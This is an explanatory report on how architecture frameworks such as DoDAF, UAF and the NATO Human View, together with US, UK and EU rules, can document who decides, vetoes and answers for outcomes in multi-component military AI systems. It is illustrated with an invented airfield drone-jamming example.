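# Using defence architecture documentation to show where human judgment sits in multi-component AI systems

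## Architecture descriptions and AI systems made of several components

An architecture description is a set of diagrams, tables and definitions that shows how a large system fits together: its parts, what they do, what they pass to one another, and which people and organisations take part. Engineers write one because a system such as an air-defence network is too complex for anyone to keep in mind all at once, and because the people who pay for it, build it and use it each need to see different parts of it. Defence ministries have standardised these documents through architecture frameworks, so that an officer or a contractor can read another programme's drawings without learning a new notation. The US version is the Department of Defense Architecture Framework, or DoDAF.

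The frameworks were developed when the pressing problem was whether systems bought separately would work together. With AI, it can also be hard to tell from the drawings who made a decision when several AI components feed into it. The frameworks can describe people, organisations and rules as well as machines, so they are a reasonable place to look for an answer, though it is less clear that they include these details where they would show who decided.

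### Viewpoints and views

A viewpoint is the set of rules for one kind of diagram or table, covering what goes in it, how to draw it and whose questions it should answer. A view is the diagram or table an architect makes by applying those rules to a particular system. For example, the conventions for floor plans are a viewpoint, and the floor plan of one house is a view. NATO's framework uses the two words this way.

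DoDAF uses these terms a little differently. In the Department of Defense's *The DoDAF Architecture Framework Version 2.02* (2010), the blank template is a "model", the template filled with data is a "view", and a "viewpoint" is an organised collection of views. A DoDAF "model" is unrelated to an AI model, so "view" is the safer word for both the template and the result in text that also discusses AI models.

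Since version 2.0 of its architecture framework, the Department of Defense has emphasised the data behind the drawings, a common store of items and links from which each view shows a selection. The *DoD Architecture Framework Version 2.02, Change 1, Volume I* (2015) compares a view to a still photograph, which shows its subject from one side only. If "duty officer" appears in both an organisation chart and a diagram of activities, both should point to the same item, a property the department calls concordance. A reader can then check what one view shows about who approves something against the other views.

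DoDAF has over fifty standard views in eight groups. The Department of Defense's *DoD Architecture Framework Version 2.02, Change 1, Volume II* (2015), the volume for architects, divides them like this:

- The All Viewpoint covers the description as a whole, with its purpose, its scope and a dictionary of its terms.
- The Capability Viewpoint sets out what the organisation needs to be able to do, and when and where it will have that ability.
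- The Data and Information Viewpoint shows what information the system handles and how the items relate to one another.
- The Operational Viewpoint shows the work, who does it and what they exchange in doing it.
- The Project Viewpoint connects those needs to the projects that will meet them.
- The Services Viewpoint describes the services that support the work, and what passes between them.
- The Standards Viewpoint lists the policies, technical standards and guidance that constrain the design.
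- The Systems Viewpoint describes the systems that support the work, their parts and their connections.

The Operational Viewpoint matters most for human judgment, together with the matrices that link it to systems and services. Whether something is described as a system or a service depends partly on its age. The Department of Defense's *Systems Viewpoint*, a page on the official DoDAF site, presents the systems views as support for older systems, which architects should redescribe as services when they update their work. An AI model that a supplier hosts and a base calls over a network fits easily as a service, while one inside a radar cabinet looks more like a system, but both raise the same questions about people.

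Volume II makes DoDAF compulsory for US defence architectures but does not require any of these standard views. It leaves the choice of views to the people who need them, on the ground that the contents of a description should depend on the decision it has to support. Architects may also design their own views, which the department calls "fit-for-purpose". The conformance rules also let them define extra terms in the description's dictionary, though at the stricter levels of conformance each new concept must be introduced as a kind of something that DoDAF already contains. For example, a veto could be a kind of activity, and a limit on someone's authority could be a kind of rule. An architect can therefore add a table of who may stop what without breaking the standard, although none of the fifty-odd standard views is such a table.

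### From DoDAF to UAF

The first American version, the C4ISR Architecture Framework, appeared in June 1996. C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In 1995, the deputy defence secretary had called for a better way of making such systems work together. Congress also passed the Clinger-Cohen Act in 1996, which made federal agencies' chief information officers responsible for a sound architecture of their agencies' information technology. DoDAF 1.0 followed in August 2003 and extended the method from command and intelligence systems to every kind of mission.

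Britain's Ministry of Defence and NATO drew on the American framework to develop their own, MODAF and NAF respectively. DoDAF 2.0, which the Department of Defense issued in May 2009, in turn included constructs from both. It also replaced the three main viewpoints of earlier versions with more specific ones and moved the emphasis from finished drawings to data.

The Unified Architecture Framework (UAF), published by the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, grew out of MODAF, DoDAF, NAF and several other frameworks. It arranges its views in a grid, with viewpoints as the rows and aspects such as structure or processes as the columns. One row is a Personnel viewpoint. DoDAF has no such viewpoint and spreads its material on people across its other viewpoints.

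DoDAF is still at version 2.02, which the Department of Defense released in August 2010 and amended with Change 1 in January 2015. The official site lists that version even under the department's new name, the Department of War. NATO issued version 4 of its framework in January 2018. The NATO framework has no data model of its own, so architects can use either UAF's or that of ArchiMate, a commercial modelling language. UAF was at version 1.2 in January 2025, with 1.3 in preparation. In its *Mission Architecture Style Guide* (2025), the Department of Defense expects UAF views to "eventually supersede" those of DoDAF 2.02 but gives no date.

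### What US guidance and rules now ask for

The style guide is the best sign of where American practice is heading. It is an appendix to the department's guide to mission engineering, which means working out what mix of forces and equipment would achieve a military aim, and it addresses the engineers who build digital models of missions. It recommends six main views, all of them from UAF:

- the goals of a scenario;
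- the breakdown of the scenario into missions and smaller parts;
- the mission thread, a sequence of tasks that would achieve the mission;
- the order of battle, a list of everything and everyone available;
- the mission engineering thread, which assigns those tasks to particular actors;
- an end-to-end view of the connections between the actors, for senior leaders.

None of this is binding. The department calls the approach "just one way" of using UAF and describes it as informative.

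A mission thread deliberately leaves out who does each task. The worked example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when a helicopter force, Task Force Normandy, set out to disable part of Iraq's early-warning system. In the baseline, the helicopters fly in clear weather. An alternative adds an aircraft to relay communications, and a further variant sets the mission in a sandstorm, where some helicopters drop light sticks to guide the rest. The mission engineering threads usually differ between such cases, but the mission thread should keep the same effects and measures.

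This is sensible for planners comparing equipment, but awkward for anyone asking about human judgment. If a classifier takes over a radar operator's job of telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones, the mission thread need not change, because "identify the target" stays in the same place. Only the mission engineering thread would show the swap, and it would show it as a change of actor, much like a change of aircraft. None of the six views comes from UAF's Personnel viewpoint. The Department of Defense mentions that viewpoint as a useful addition, and points offices that already chart the people and organisations in a process to one of the viewpoint's views, but an architect who drew only the starter set would include no Personnel views.

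Whether anyone must still draw DoDAF views depends on the rule in question. The obligation to produce particular views came from outside DoDAF, notably from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process the US military used to decide what new equipment it needed. The Department of Defense explained in 2010 that the owners of JCIDS required specific sets of DoDAF products in specific documents, including the Capability Development Document.

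Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy moved to end JCIDS in a memo of 20 August 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memo of 7 November with the same title as the August memo, places the reform under an executive order on modernising defence acquisition.

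The end of JCIDS removes one of the main reasons for drawing a particular view, but probably not every reason. The Clinger-Cohen Act calls for an architecture of information technology, though it does not prescribe DoDAF's form. The official site still carries the version of DoDAF whose Volume II requires defence architectures to follow the framework. That volume also refers to guidance from the department and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that requires particular views, and the end of JCIDS does not by itself cancel all of it. A programme office would have to check its contract and its service's instructions. Offices will probably draw fewer views solely to satisfy a form, and they now have more freedom to decide whether to record who holds authority over an AI system.

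### What people do in a composite AI system

In a composite AI system, several AI models and ordinary programs pass results to one another before a decision or action. The definition includes ordinary programs because even a single line of code that discards low scores can matter more to the outcome than the model that produced them. That line determines which results later components and people see.

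DoDAF can describe an AI system made of several components. It calls whatever carries out an activity a "performer", and in the conceptual model in Volume I a performer can be a system, a service, an organisation, a person in a role or any mixture of these. Up to version 1.5 "system" meant computer hardware and software, but since version 2.0 it has meant any assemblage of interacting components, including human ones. An architect can therefore draw one box labelled "counter-drone system", put an officer and six programs inside it, and attach the activity "engage drone" to the box. This follows DoDAF's rules, but a reader couldn't tell from the drawing whether the officer had any part in the engagement.

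Showing a system's internal components helps only if the architect also specifies what the officer does among them. "Takes part" is too vague, and five roles are worth distinguishing.

To inform is to supply facts, a score or a summary and leave the conclusion to others. To recommend is to propose a course of action that someone else can refuse. To decide is to make the choice that leads to the action and without which it would not happen. To veto is to stop or reverse an action that would otherwise go ahead. To answer for the result is to have to explain it afterwards and bear the consequences, even if one did nothing at the time.

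Deciding and vetoing are easy to confuse, since both can involve an officer in front of a screen with a button. The difference is what happens if the officer does nothing. An officer who decides must press the button before any action is taken. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless the officer presses the button, so if the officer is distracted or overloaded, the software's choice in effect stands. A veto also gives the officer less control, because it offers no way to pick a different action.

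Software can inform, recommend, and apply a choice that a person made in advance, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable for the result. One post may hold several of the five parts, or different parts for different actions.

DoDAF's basic vocabulary is better at showing who is accountable for an activity than at showing what part each person plays in a decision. Its conceptual model has one relation between people and work, "performers perform activities", which covers informing, recommending, deciding and vetoing alike. For accountability, the Department of Defense defines a "performer capable of responsibility" as a person in a role who is accountable for an activity. Volume II also applies the term to types of organisation, and with an organisation it is harder to say who would explain the result. An architect can partly work around the single relation by splitting the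 work into two activities with two performers, such as "recommend jamming" and "approve jamming". The names of the activities then carry the distinction, so it lasts only as long as everyone chooses those names carefully.

### An airfield's defence against drones

In an invented example, an airfield has a system that spots small drones and jams the radio links that control them. Six software components work in sequence. A "track" is the running record of one object in the air.

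| Component | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Picks out possible objects in the sensor data | Detections |
| Fusion model | Combines detections that belong to the same object | Tracks |
| Classifier | Scores each track from 0 to 1 for hostility | Scored tracks |
| Filter | Drops every track that scores under 0.3 | The remaining tracks |
| Language model | Writes a short summary of each remaining track | Summaries |
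| Planner | Recommends ignoring, watching or jamming | A recommendation |

The detector, the fusion model, the classifier and the language model either provide information or prepare material for something that does, and the planner makes recommendations. The filter differs from the others because dropping a track is neither advice nor information. A classifier score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the drone is hostile only if someone has compared the classifier's scores with what the objects turned out to be.

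Three posts matter. The supplier's engineer configures the software, including setting the filter's threshold to 0.3. The duty officer reads the summary and the recommendation, then approves or refuses jamming. Jamming cannot start without that approval, so the duty officer decides, in the sense above. If the supplier changed the software so that jamming began after ten seconds unless someone objected, the duty officer would have only a veto, even though the screen was the same. The base commander is in charge of the airfield and answers for its defence, but usually does not see individual tracks.

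Suppose two drones approach on the same night. The classifier gives one of them a score of 0.72. Its track passes the filter, the language model describes it, the planner recommends jamming, and the duty officer reads the summary and approves. Anyone who later asks who decided can find the officer's name and the time of approval.

The other drone scores 0.29. The filter drops its track, so the language model writes nothing about it, the planner recommends nothing, and the duty officer never learns of the drone. If it later damages an aircraft, the investigators will find a threshold that the engineer entered when configuring the system, perhaps months earlier and perhaps without the base commander's knowledge. They will find no recommendation to ignore the drone and no refusal by the duty officer.

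## What the documentation has to show

### Starting from the intended use

DoDAF sets out six steps for making an architecture description, and the finished views come last. The process appears in the DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *DOD Architecture Framework Version 2.02*, the guide to architecture development on the official site ("DOW" is the Department of War). The architect:

1. determines what the description is for;
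2. sets its scope;
3. works out what data it needs;
4. collects, organises and stores the data;
5. analyses the data against the purpose;
6. presents the results in a form that suits the people who will use them to make decisions.

If the analysis turns up a gap, the architect goes back and repeats steps three to five.

The first step is to set out the description's purpose, the methods, the kinds of data needed, the possible effects on others and the criteria for success. Most of this information comes from the "process owner", the person responsible for the work being described, who also approves the finished description. This arrangement suits a description meant to help its owner buy or improve something, but it works less well for establishing who was responsible for a decision, because the process owner may be one of the people under examination. At the airfield, the process owner would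 probably be the base commander, who might accept diagrams that start at the duty officer's screen.

The purpose statement for the airfield should therefore name a different reader, such as an investigator who arrives a year after an incident and can't question the engineer. It could read: "To let an investigator establish, from these documents alone, who decided what happened to any track, including a track that no person saw." The last few words affect the second step, scope, because a description that started at the duty officer's screen would leave out the drone that scored 0.29, the filter that dropped it and the engineer who configured the filter.

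The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer also calls each description a snapshot in time, so this one needs a date and a software version. If the engineer raises the threshold to 0.4 in March, readers can't use a January description to explain what the filter did in April. The guide mentions performance and customer satisfaction as measures of success, but a better measure here would be whether someone who has never seen the system can trace both drones through the documents.

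### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Rules on military and high-risk AI already require developers to document some aspects of human roles. The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The vagueness gives an architect very little to put in a diagram, but it is defensible as policy, since a gun with seconds to hit an incoming missile leaves no time for the deliberation that a planned strike allows.

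The directive's wording may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, but one may exist, so a programme office should check the department's directives website before relying on the 2023 text. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may also become law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a June 2026 draft defence bill that would require personnel to exercise such judgment in those words, though repeating the phrase in a statute would not by itself make it more precise.

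The directive's most concrete provisions on human roles concern the operator's interface and training. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also review the design before formal development, and three must review the weapon again before fielding. These provisions identify the officials who approved the weapon, but they do not produce a list of who decides what when a unit uses it.

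The directive also does not require a diagram of human roles or a log of individual decisions, though its call for technology that relevant personnel can audit suggests a log. It mentions a "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another, and changes to that table may mean retesting the whole system. An officer's approval would appear in such a table, if at all, only as the event that moves the system from one state to the next.

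Many weapons never reach senior review because the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under the definition, software may find, track and identify potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator decides whether to select them. If a jammer counts as a weapon system, the airfield's system would fit this definition on an American base. The filter would be part of the software that determines what the officer sees, and the directive would not require anyone to record who chose 0.3.

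If the supplier made the change described earlier, so that jamming began after ten seconds unless the duty officer objected, the system could engage a target without further input. That would make it an autonomous weapon under operator supervision. It would probably still avoid senior review, because one exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment and another covers supervised systems that defend occupied installations against urgent or massed attacks. The developer would have to document, before formal development and again before fielding, that the intended use fell within an exemption. But the duty officer's role would have changed from deciding whether to jam to being able to veto it, and the paperwork might reflect this only by citing a different paragraph of the directive.

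Public descriptions of real weapons show the same ambiguity. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can veto an engagement. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision to engage. The drone can work either way, so documents about its capabilities would not show which arrangement was in use. A reader would need to know how a particular unit had set it up. The article also suggests that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms, which would be hard to fit under a directive that classifies one weapon system at a time.

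American counter-drone policy has created a written record of some human decisions. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo of 5 November 2026, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The record is of some use to an investigator, but it covers only decisions that delayed or blocked the use of equipment. It could include a commander who held back a jammer until someone had tested its classifier, but not one who accepted the jammer untested.

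### The UK's JSP 936

Britain comes closer to requiring the information an investigator would need. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to defence projects that include AI, from weapons to personnel software. For every agreed context of use, a project must provide "an overall articulation" of where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, the project must reassess how people exert control and whether the lines of responsibility are still clear.

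This is a duty to make a statement, and the paragraph that imposes it doesn't prescribe a form, so a diagram or a few sentences would do. JSP 936 is more specific about named people. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that all of them had done so. When a system passes from development into use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board must also send the ministry's leadership a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

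Below that level, the Ministry of Defence requires projects to identify who is responsible for the factors that contribute to an outcome, and gives the correctness of training data as an example. A filter's threshold is surely such a factor, so someone has to be responsible for setting it at 0.3. A developer could read the requirement more narrowly and name someone only for the training data.

JSP 936 uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for good practice, and some of its most useful provisions are in the second group. Under one of these, a project whose AI system advises an operator should identify the operator's other sources of information, to show how much influence the advice may have. At the airfield, this would quickly show that the duty officer has little information beyond the summary and the recommendation, but a project could skip this step and still meet its compulsory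 duties.

The compulsory statement can be vague too. "The duty officer provides context-appropriate human involvement and the base commander is accountable" would arguably satisfy the wording, but an investigator would learn nothing from it about the second drone. The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and lets projects depart from requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the added risk. Part 2 of JSP 936, which gives guidance on good practice, might set a higher standard, but *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a military AI ethics tool, describes it as unavailable to the general public.

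### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains the most detailed documentation duties of the three, but Article 2 exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that also sold the airfield's software to a civilian airport could not rely on the exemption for that sale, and would have to meet the duties below if the software counted as high-risk. For a defence ministry, the Act is mainly useful as an example of a fuller rule.

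As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A supplier should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act for its deadline.

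Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into use, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including how the software components feed into one another, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and an assessment of the measures people need to oversee the system. A diagram is the obvious way to show the components, though a provider could describe them in prose.

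Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The log generally doesn't have to show who made a decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, it must identify the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

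Annex IV requires the responsible persons to sign and date test reports. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, but their names don't have to appear in the provider's documentation. A provider could therefore record that the filter drops tracks below 0.3 "to reduce operator workload" without showing who made that choice. It could also document a stop button without stating how much time an operator has to press it.

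### Six questions for the reader

The engineer Tony Gillespie requires that decisions be traceable to a person, which is stricter than any of these rules. An architect can test such a requirement by checking whether a reader could answer six questions about each decision from the documents alone.

1. **What is decided?** The answer should give the choice and its possible outcomes, including outcomes that follow automatically, such as dropping a track.
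2. **Who holds the decision?** The answer should be a post. If software decides under a rule that a person set in advance, which makes it a delegated decision, the holder is the post with authority over that rule.
3. **What does that holder see?** This covers the information available at the moment of choice, and anything that earlier components removed or condensed.
4. **Who can stop it, and in what time?** The documents should name a post and give the time between the first warning and the point at which stopping no longer helps.
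5. **Who set the rules beforehand?** Rules include thresholds, default actions and the instructions given to a language model. The reader needs to know who entered them, who approved them and when.
6. **Who answers for it?** The answer should again be a post, known as the accountable post.

The airfield's two drones produce very different answers.

| Question | Drone that scored 0.72 | Drone that scored 0.29 |
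|---|---|---|
| What is decided? | Whether to jam it | Whether anyone looks at it |
| Who holds the decision? | The duty officer | Unclear: the engineer entered the threshold, but nobody recorded who had authority over it |
| What does that holder see? | A summary and a recommendation | Nothing on the night; unknown for the day the engineer set the threshold |
| Who can stop it, and in what time? | The duty officer, by refusing, before the drone arrives | Nobody |
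| Who set the rules beforehand? | The engineer | The engineer |
| Who answers for it? | The base commander | The base commander, who may never have heard of the threshold |

The second and fifth questions both lead to the engineer in the case of the second drone, but they are separate because someone can enter a number without having the right to choose it. If the base commander had approved 0.3 in writing, the decision would have been the commander's, and the engineer would only have carried it out. Without that approval, the engineer in effect settled a question about the defence of the airfield, perhaps while thinking of it as a way to reduce clutter on the screen.

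The third and fourth questions are meant to expose nominal human control, in which a person has a role on paper but lacks the time, information or power to affect the outcome. The duty officer decides whether to jam, but if the drone is 20 seconds away and the summary takes 15 seconds to read, the officer has five seconds to question the recommendation. The documents should therefore give these times as numbers, because "before the drone arrives" is too vague.

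Choices made under the same rule can share an entry, so nobody has to answer the six questions separately for each of the thousands of small choices a system like this makes every minute. The filter needs one set of answers for its threshold, however many tracks it drops. An answer can also be unwelcome and still pass: a base commander who reads "nobody can stop it" learns that something may need fixing, which would not be clear from "the operator, as appropriate".

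## Listing the decisions and naming who holds them

A decision register lists every decision a system makes or shapes. Each row gives the decision, the post that holds it, the rule that applies and the accountable post. This covers four of the six questions. The other two, what the holder sees and how long anyone has to stop the process, need their own documents.

None of DoDAF's standard views is a register, but an architect can collect most of the entries from four of the operational views:

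- OV-5 shows the activities.
- OV-4 shows the organisation.
- OV-2 shows who needs to exchange what with whom.
- OV-6a shows the rules.

Copying from them isn't enough, because an architect can draw all four correctly and still leave out whoever decides.

### Activities without people

OV-5 comes in two forms. OV-5a is a tree of activities, which might have "defend the airfield" at the top and "detect", "assess" and "respond" beneath it. OV-5b uses arrows to show what passes between the activities. Since deciding is a kind of activity, OV-5b is the natural place to start a register of decisions. The architect can follow the arrows and stop wherever a track could go more than one way.

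But an activity gives very little indication of who does it. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *OV-5a*, the official text on both forms, defines an operational activity as the work required, "specified independently of how it is carried out". Other views cover how the work is done by describing the functions of systems and services. Activities should also come from doctrine and be worded generically enough to allow a range of solutions. As with a mission thread, the drawing can stay the same when a machine takes over a person's work.

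The airfield's OV-5b might therefore contain a single activity called "assess tracks", with detections going in and threats coming out. That one activity covers most of the software, including the filter that dropped the drone with a score of 0.29.

The choice of threshold is even harder to find. The engineer made it once, while configuring the software, so it isn't a step in processing each track. Doctrine written before the classifier existed is unlikely to mention it either. The architect should also go through the views of system and service functions and ask what someone had to choose before each function could run, such as the single number that sets the filter's threshold.

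### How a person can disappear into a system

The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *Performers* calls the performer the "Who" of an architecture, although a performer can be a machine or a mixture of people and machines. It also allows an architect to allocate a system's functions to hardware or software, or to personnel "when the person is considered integral to the system", but it gives no test for deciding when a person is integral.

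For a register, the architect has to treat the duty officer as separate from the system and give the post its own entry. For calculating how fast the system reacts, the architect could reasonably count the officer as part of it, because the officer sits at its console, the jammer can't start without the officer's approval, and the officer's reading time adds to the delay. "Approve jamming" would then be a system function, listed beside "drop low-scoring tracks".

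DoDAF also distinguishes two ways of linking a performer to an activity. A performer "assigned to" an activity carries it out, while one "allocated to" it may only take part in a larger process that contains the activity, so only an assignment is good evidence of who did the work. For example, an architect could allocate the duty officer to "defend the airfield" without assigning the officer to "assess tracks".

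A description of requirements may leave out performers, which is reasonable early in a project because the ministry may not yet know whether a person or a machine will do a job. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer treats that choice as a trade-off to analyse for performance, cost and other factors. Once the trade-offs are mature, the project can declare an "allocated baseline", which fixes who or what does each job. By then, the architect should have recorded in the register who or what holds every decision. Until then, "not yet decided" is a better entry than a blank, which a reader could take to mean that nobody holds the decision.

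### Who commands and who exchanges

OV-4 is close to an ordinary organisation chart. It can show a typical structure, such as a brigade's, or a real organisation at a particular date. According to the DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *OV-4*, it typically shows command relationships rather than workflow relationships. The airfield's chart would show that the duty officer reports to the base commander, but not which of them can start the jammer.

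The chart could easily omit the engineer, who works for the supplier and is outside the chain of command. However, OV-4 can also show relationships that aren't hierarchical, and the official example is one between a customer and a supplier. A line of that kind between the base and the company would show an investigator that the person who entered 0.3 did not take orders from the base commander. DoDAF doesn't prescribe a fixed set of relationships for the chart, and "delegates authority to" would be a useful one to add if each line also named the decision it covers.

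A DoDAF chart of a real organisation can include specific posts, but DoDAF does not depict individual people. Naming posts suits a register of decisions, because the authority to jam belongs to whoever is duty officer that night. An investigator who wants the officer's name also needs the duty roster.

OV-2 uses arrows called needlines to show a need to exchange something, usually information but possibly money, people or equipment. The boxes at either end can represent many kinds of things. UNICOM's *OV-02 Operational Resource Flow Description diagrams*, a manual for modelling software, lists people, organisations, services and systems among the permitted symbols.

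A needline can also leave out intermediate steps. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *OV-2* describes information that is produced at location A, routed through B and used at C. The diagram shows an arrow from A to C and omits B. This does no harm if B only passes the information on. The airfield's filter, however, removes some of the tracks it receives. An architect who thought it only passed them on might draw one arrow from the sensors to the duty officer and label it "tracks", and readers would assume that the officer receives all of them. Showing how results flow between the components takes a more detailed diagram.

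### When the standard views do show responsibility

A defender of DoDAF could reply that OV-5 and OV-2 were meant to be used together. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer says that OV-5, when coupled with OV-2, can "clearly delineate lines of responsibility for activities". This is true of well-made views. An architect can divide OV-5b into swim lanes, parallel bands with one performer in each. If "recommend a response" is in the planner's lane and "approve jamming" is in the duty officer's, a reader can see who does each. IDEF0, one of the notations DoDAF suggests for OV-5b, has a separate kind of arrow for the person or machine that carries out an activity.

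This works only if each activity contains at most one decision and each lane belongs to a single post or program. DoDAF requires neither. Even listing the activities on an OV-2 is optional, and the DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer suggests it "if space permits".

The two views are also better at showing who does something than who has the right to do it. Suppose the architect adds a lane for the supplier, puts "set the threshold" in it, and draws a needline that carries the value 0.3 to the airfield. An investigator would then know that the engineer entered the number, but not whether anyone had authorised the engineer to choose it.

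### Rules and who made them

Authority depends partly on rules, which belong in OV-6a. *MODAF OV-6a Operational Rules Model*, a manual page by the software company No Magic on the British version of the view, explains that rules need a separate view because the other operational views mostly describe what an organisation can do, and leave out what it must do or cannot do. A rule can state a condition and its consequence, such as "if a track scores under 0.3, the filter drops it".

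An architect might never come across that rule. According to the *OV-6a Operational Rules Model* page on AcqNotes, a reference site about US defence acquisition, mission-level rules may come from doctrine, guidance and rules of engagement. The threshold is only in the supplier's configuration file.

Although 0.3 looks like a technical setting, it is still a rule in DoDAF's sense because it limits which drones the duty officer can respond to. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *Rules* treats rules as existing whether or not anyone has written them down. One of its examples is a requirement that security fences be ten feet high, which looks like a fact about fences but limits what the builders may do.

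The official text also warns that organisations that pick up their rules while studying something else can end up with contradictory ones. Suppose the base's standing orders require the duty officer to see every unidentified object near the runway. The filter would break that order whenever it dropped such an object, and perhaps nobody would notice until an architect put that order and the filter's rule in one table.

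OV-6a also has no obvious place for a rule's author. Visual Paradigm, which makes modelling software, tells users to select the elements that a rule constrains and then enter its wording. Those elements can include performers, so a rule can apply to a single post. The instructions don't include a step for recording who made the rule or who may change it. Both need to be added to the register, along with the date.

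### The NATO Human View

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, had already complained that architecture frameworks neglect people. In *The Human Viewpoint*, Handley and Knapp asked "Where are the Humans?" of frameworks such as DoDAF 2.0. They recommended the NATO Human View, a set of eight documents called products, which grew out of a NATO workshop in July 2007. In *NATO Human View Architecture and Human Networks*, Handley and Houston explain that workshop participants designed it to be independent of any one framework. An architect can therefore add the products to a DoDAF description as fit-for-purpose views.

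| Product | What it covers | What it might contain at the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| HV-A Concept | An overall picture of the people in the system | The three posts and the software they deal with |
| HV-B Constraints | Human limits that affect roles and tasks | How long an officer can watch a screen attentively |
| HV-C Tasks | The activities that people carry out | Read the summary; approve or refuse jamming |
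| HV-D Roles | The roles of people who interact with the system | Duty officer, engineer, base commander |
| HV-E Human Network | Communication between people, especially in teams | The duty officer's line to the base commander |
| HV-F Training | The training people need and how they will get it | Practice with summaries that are fluent but wrong |
| HV-G Metrics | Priorities and performance criteria for people | The time an officer takes to read a summary |
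| HV-H Human Dynamics | How the people and tasks in the other products interact over time | A simulated attack by several drones |

HV-C and HV-D are the most useful for a register. Because HV-C covers only human tasks, "approve jamming" keeps its own entry and can't be listed as a system function. But HV-C omits decisions made by software, so combining it with the list of system functions gives a fuller picture than either alone.

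A list of tasks can leave out a decision. Handley and Knapp give a task list for preparing a military briefing. It includes assessing the need to share the material with foreign partners, assessing whether the material complies with disclosure policies, and posting the finished slide. Somebody presumably decides whether the partners will get the slide, but the list has no task for that. When a task uses a verb like "assess" or "review", the architect of a register should ask who acts on the result.

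HV-D records each role's authority, but defines it as a level of access, meaning roughly whether someone is able to get at a task. This is narrower than the right to decide. The engineer has a password and can change the threshold, while the base commander, who is in charge of the airfield's defence, may not even have an account on the system. By HV-D's definition, the engineer has authority over the threshold and the commander has none. The access level is still worth recording, because an investigator can use it to see who could have changed the threshold, but the right to change it needs a separate column.

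HV-H can help show whether a role is realistic. Handley and Houston describe how to model "reachback", in which people at the front consult colleagues elsewhere, in a US Army simulation tool called IMPRINT. On the tool's workload scale of 0 to 7, they raise the mental demand of a task from 4.6 to 6.8 when the team is spread out, and the demand of speaking from 2 to 4. If a role's total workload passes a set limit, its simulated performance suffers, and the person may drop or delay tasks. These figures are inputs to the model, not measurements of a real team, so the results depend on choosing them well. A similar simulation of the airfield could still show that one officer can't consider five recommendations at once.

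### What UAF's personnel views add

UAF made people a standard part of the framework. Hause (2017), in *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF) Human Views*, traces UAF's personnel views to human factors work by NATO and Britain's Ministry of Defence. An earlier analysis had found that the British framework, MODAF, already contained 95 per cent of the elements those views needed. If DoDAF was similar, Handley and Knapp were objecting less to missing concepts than to the lack of one place to put them together.

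The British and NATO product codes use letters differently. HV-D covers roles in the NATO set but organisation in the British one, where roles are in HV-F. Anyone who cites "HV-D" in a register should therefore specify which set they mean.

Hause illustrates the UAF views with the rescue of a yacht in distress:

- The taxonomy and structure views list the types of post and show how they fit into organisations.
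- The connectivity view shows the possible interactions between them, including command relationships.
- The process view shows the functions that people carry out.
- The state view shows how a team changes its behaviour, for example from waiting to searching.
- The interaction view puts the messages between posts in order of time.
- The constraint views link posts to competences, working conditions and performance targets.
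- The roadmap views show who is available to fill each post and how the organisation changes.

The main gain for a register is that posts are separate items, which an architect can link to responsibilities and named people. In the example, Peter Pilot fills the post of rescue helicopter pilot from January 2010 to January 2014. This goes further than DoDAF. However, a duty officer's post changes hands too often for an architect to keep the diagram current, so a link to the roster would work better.

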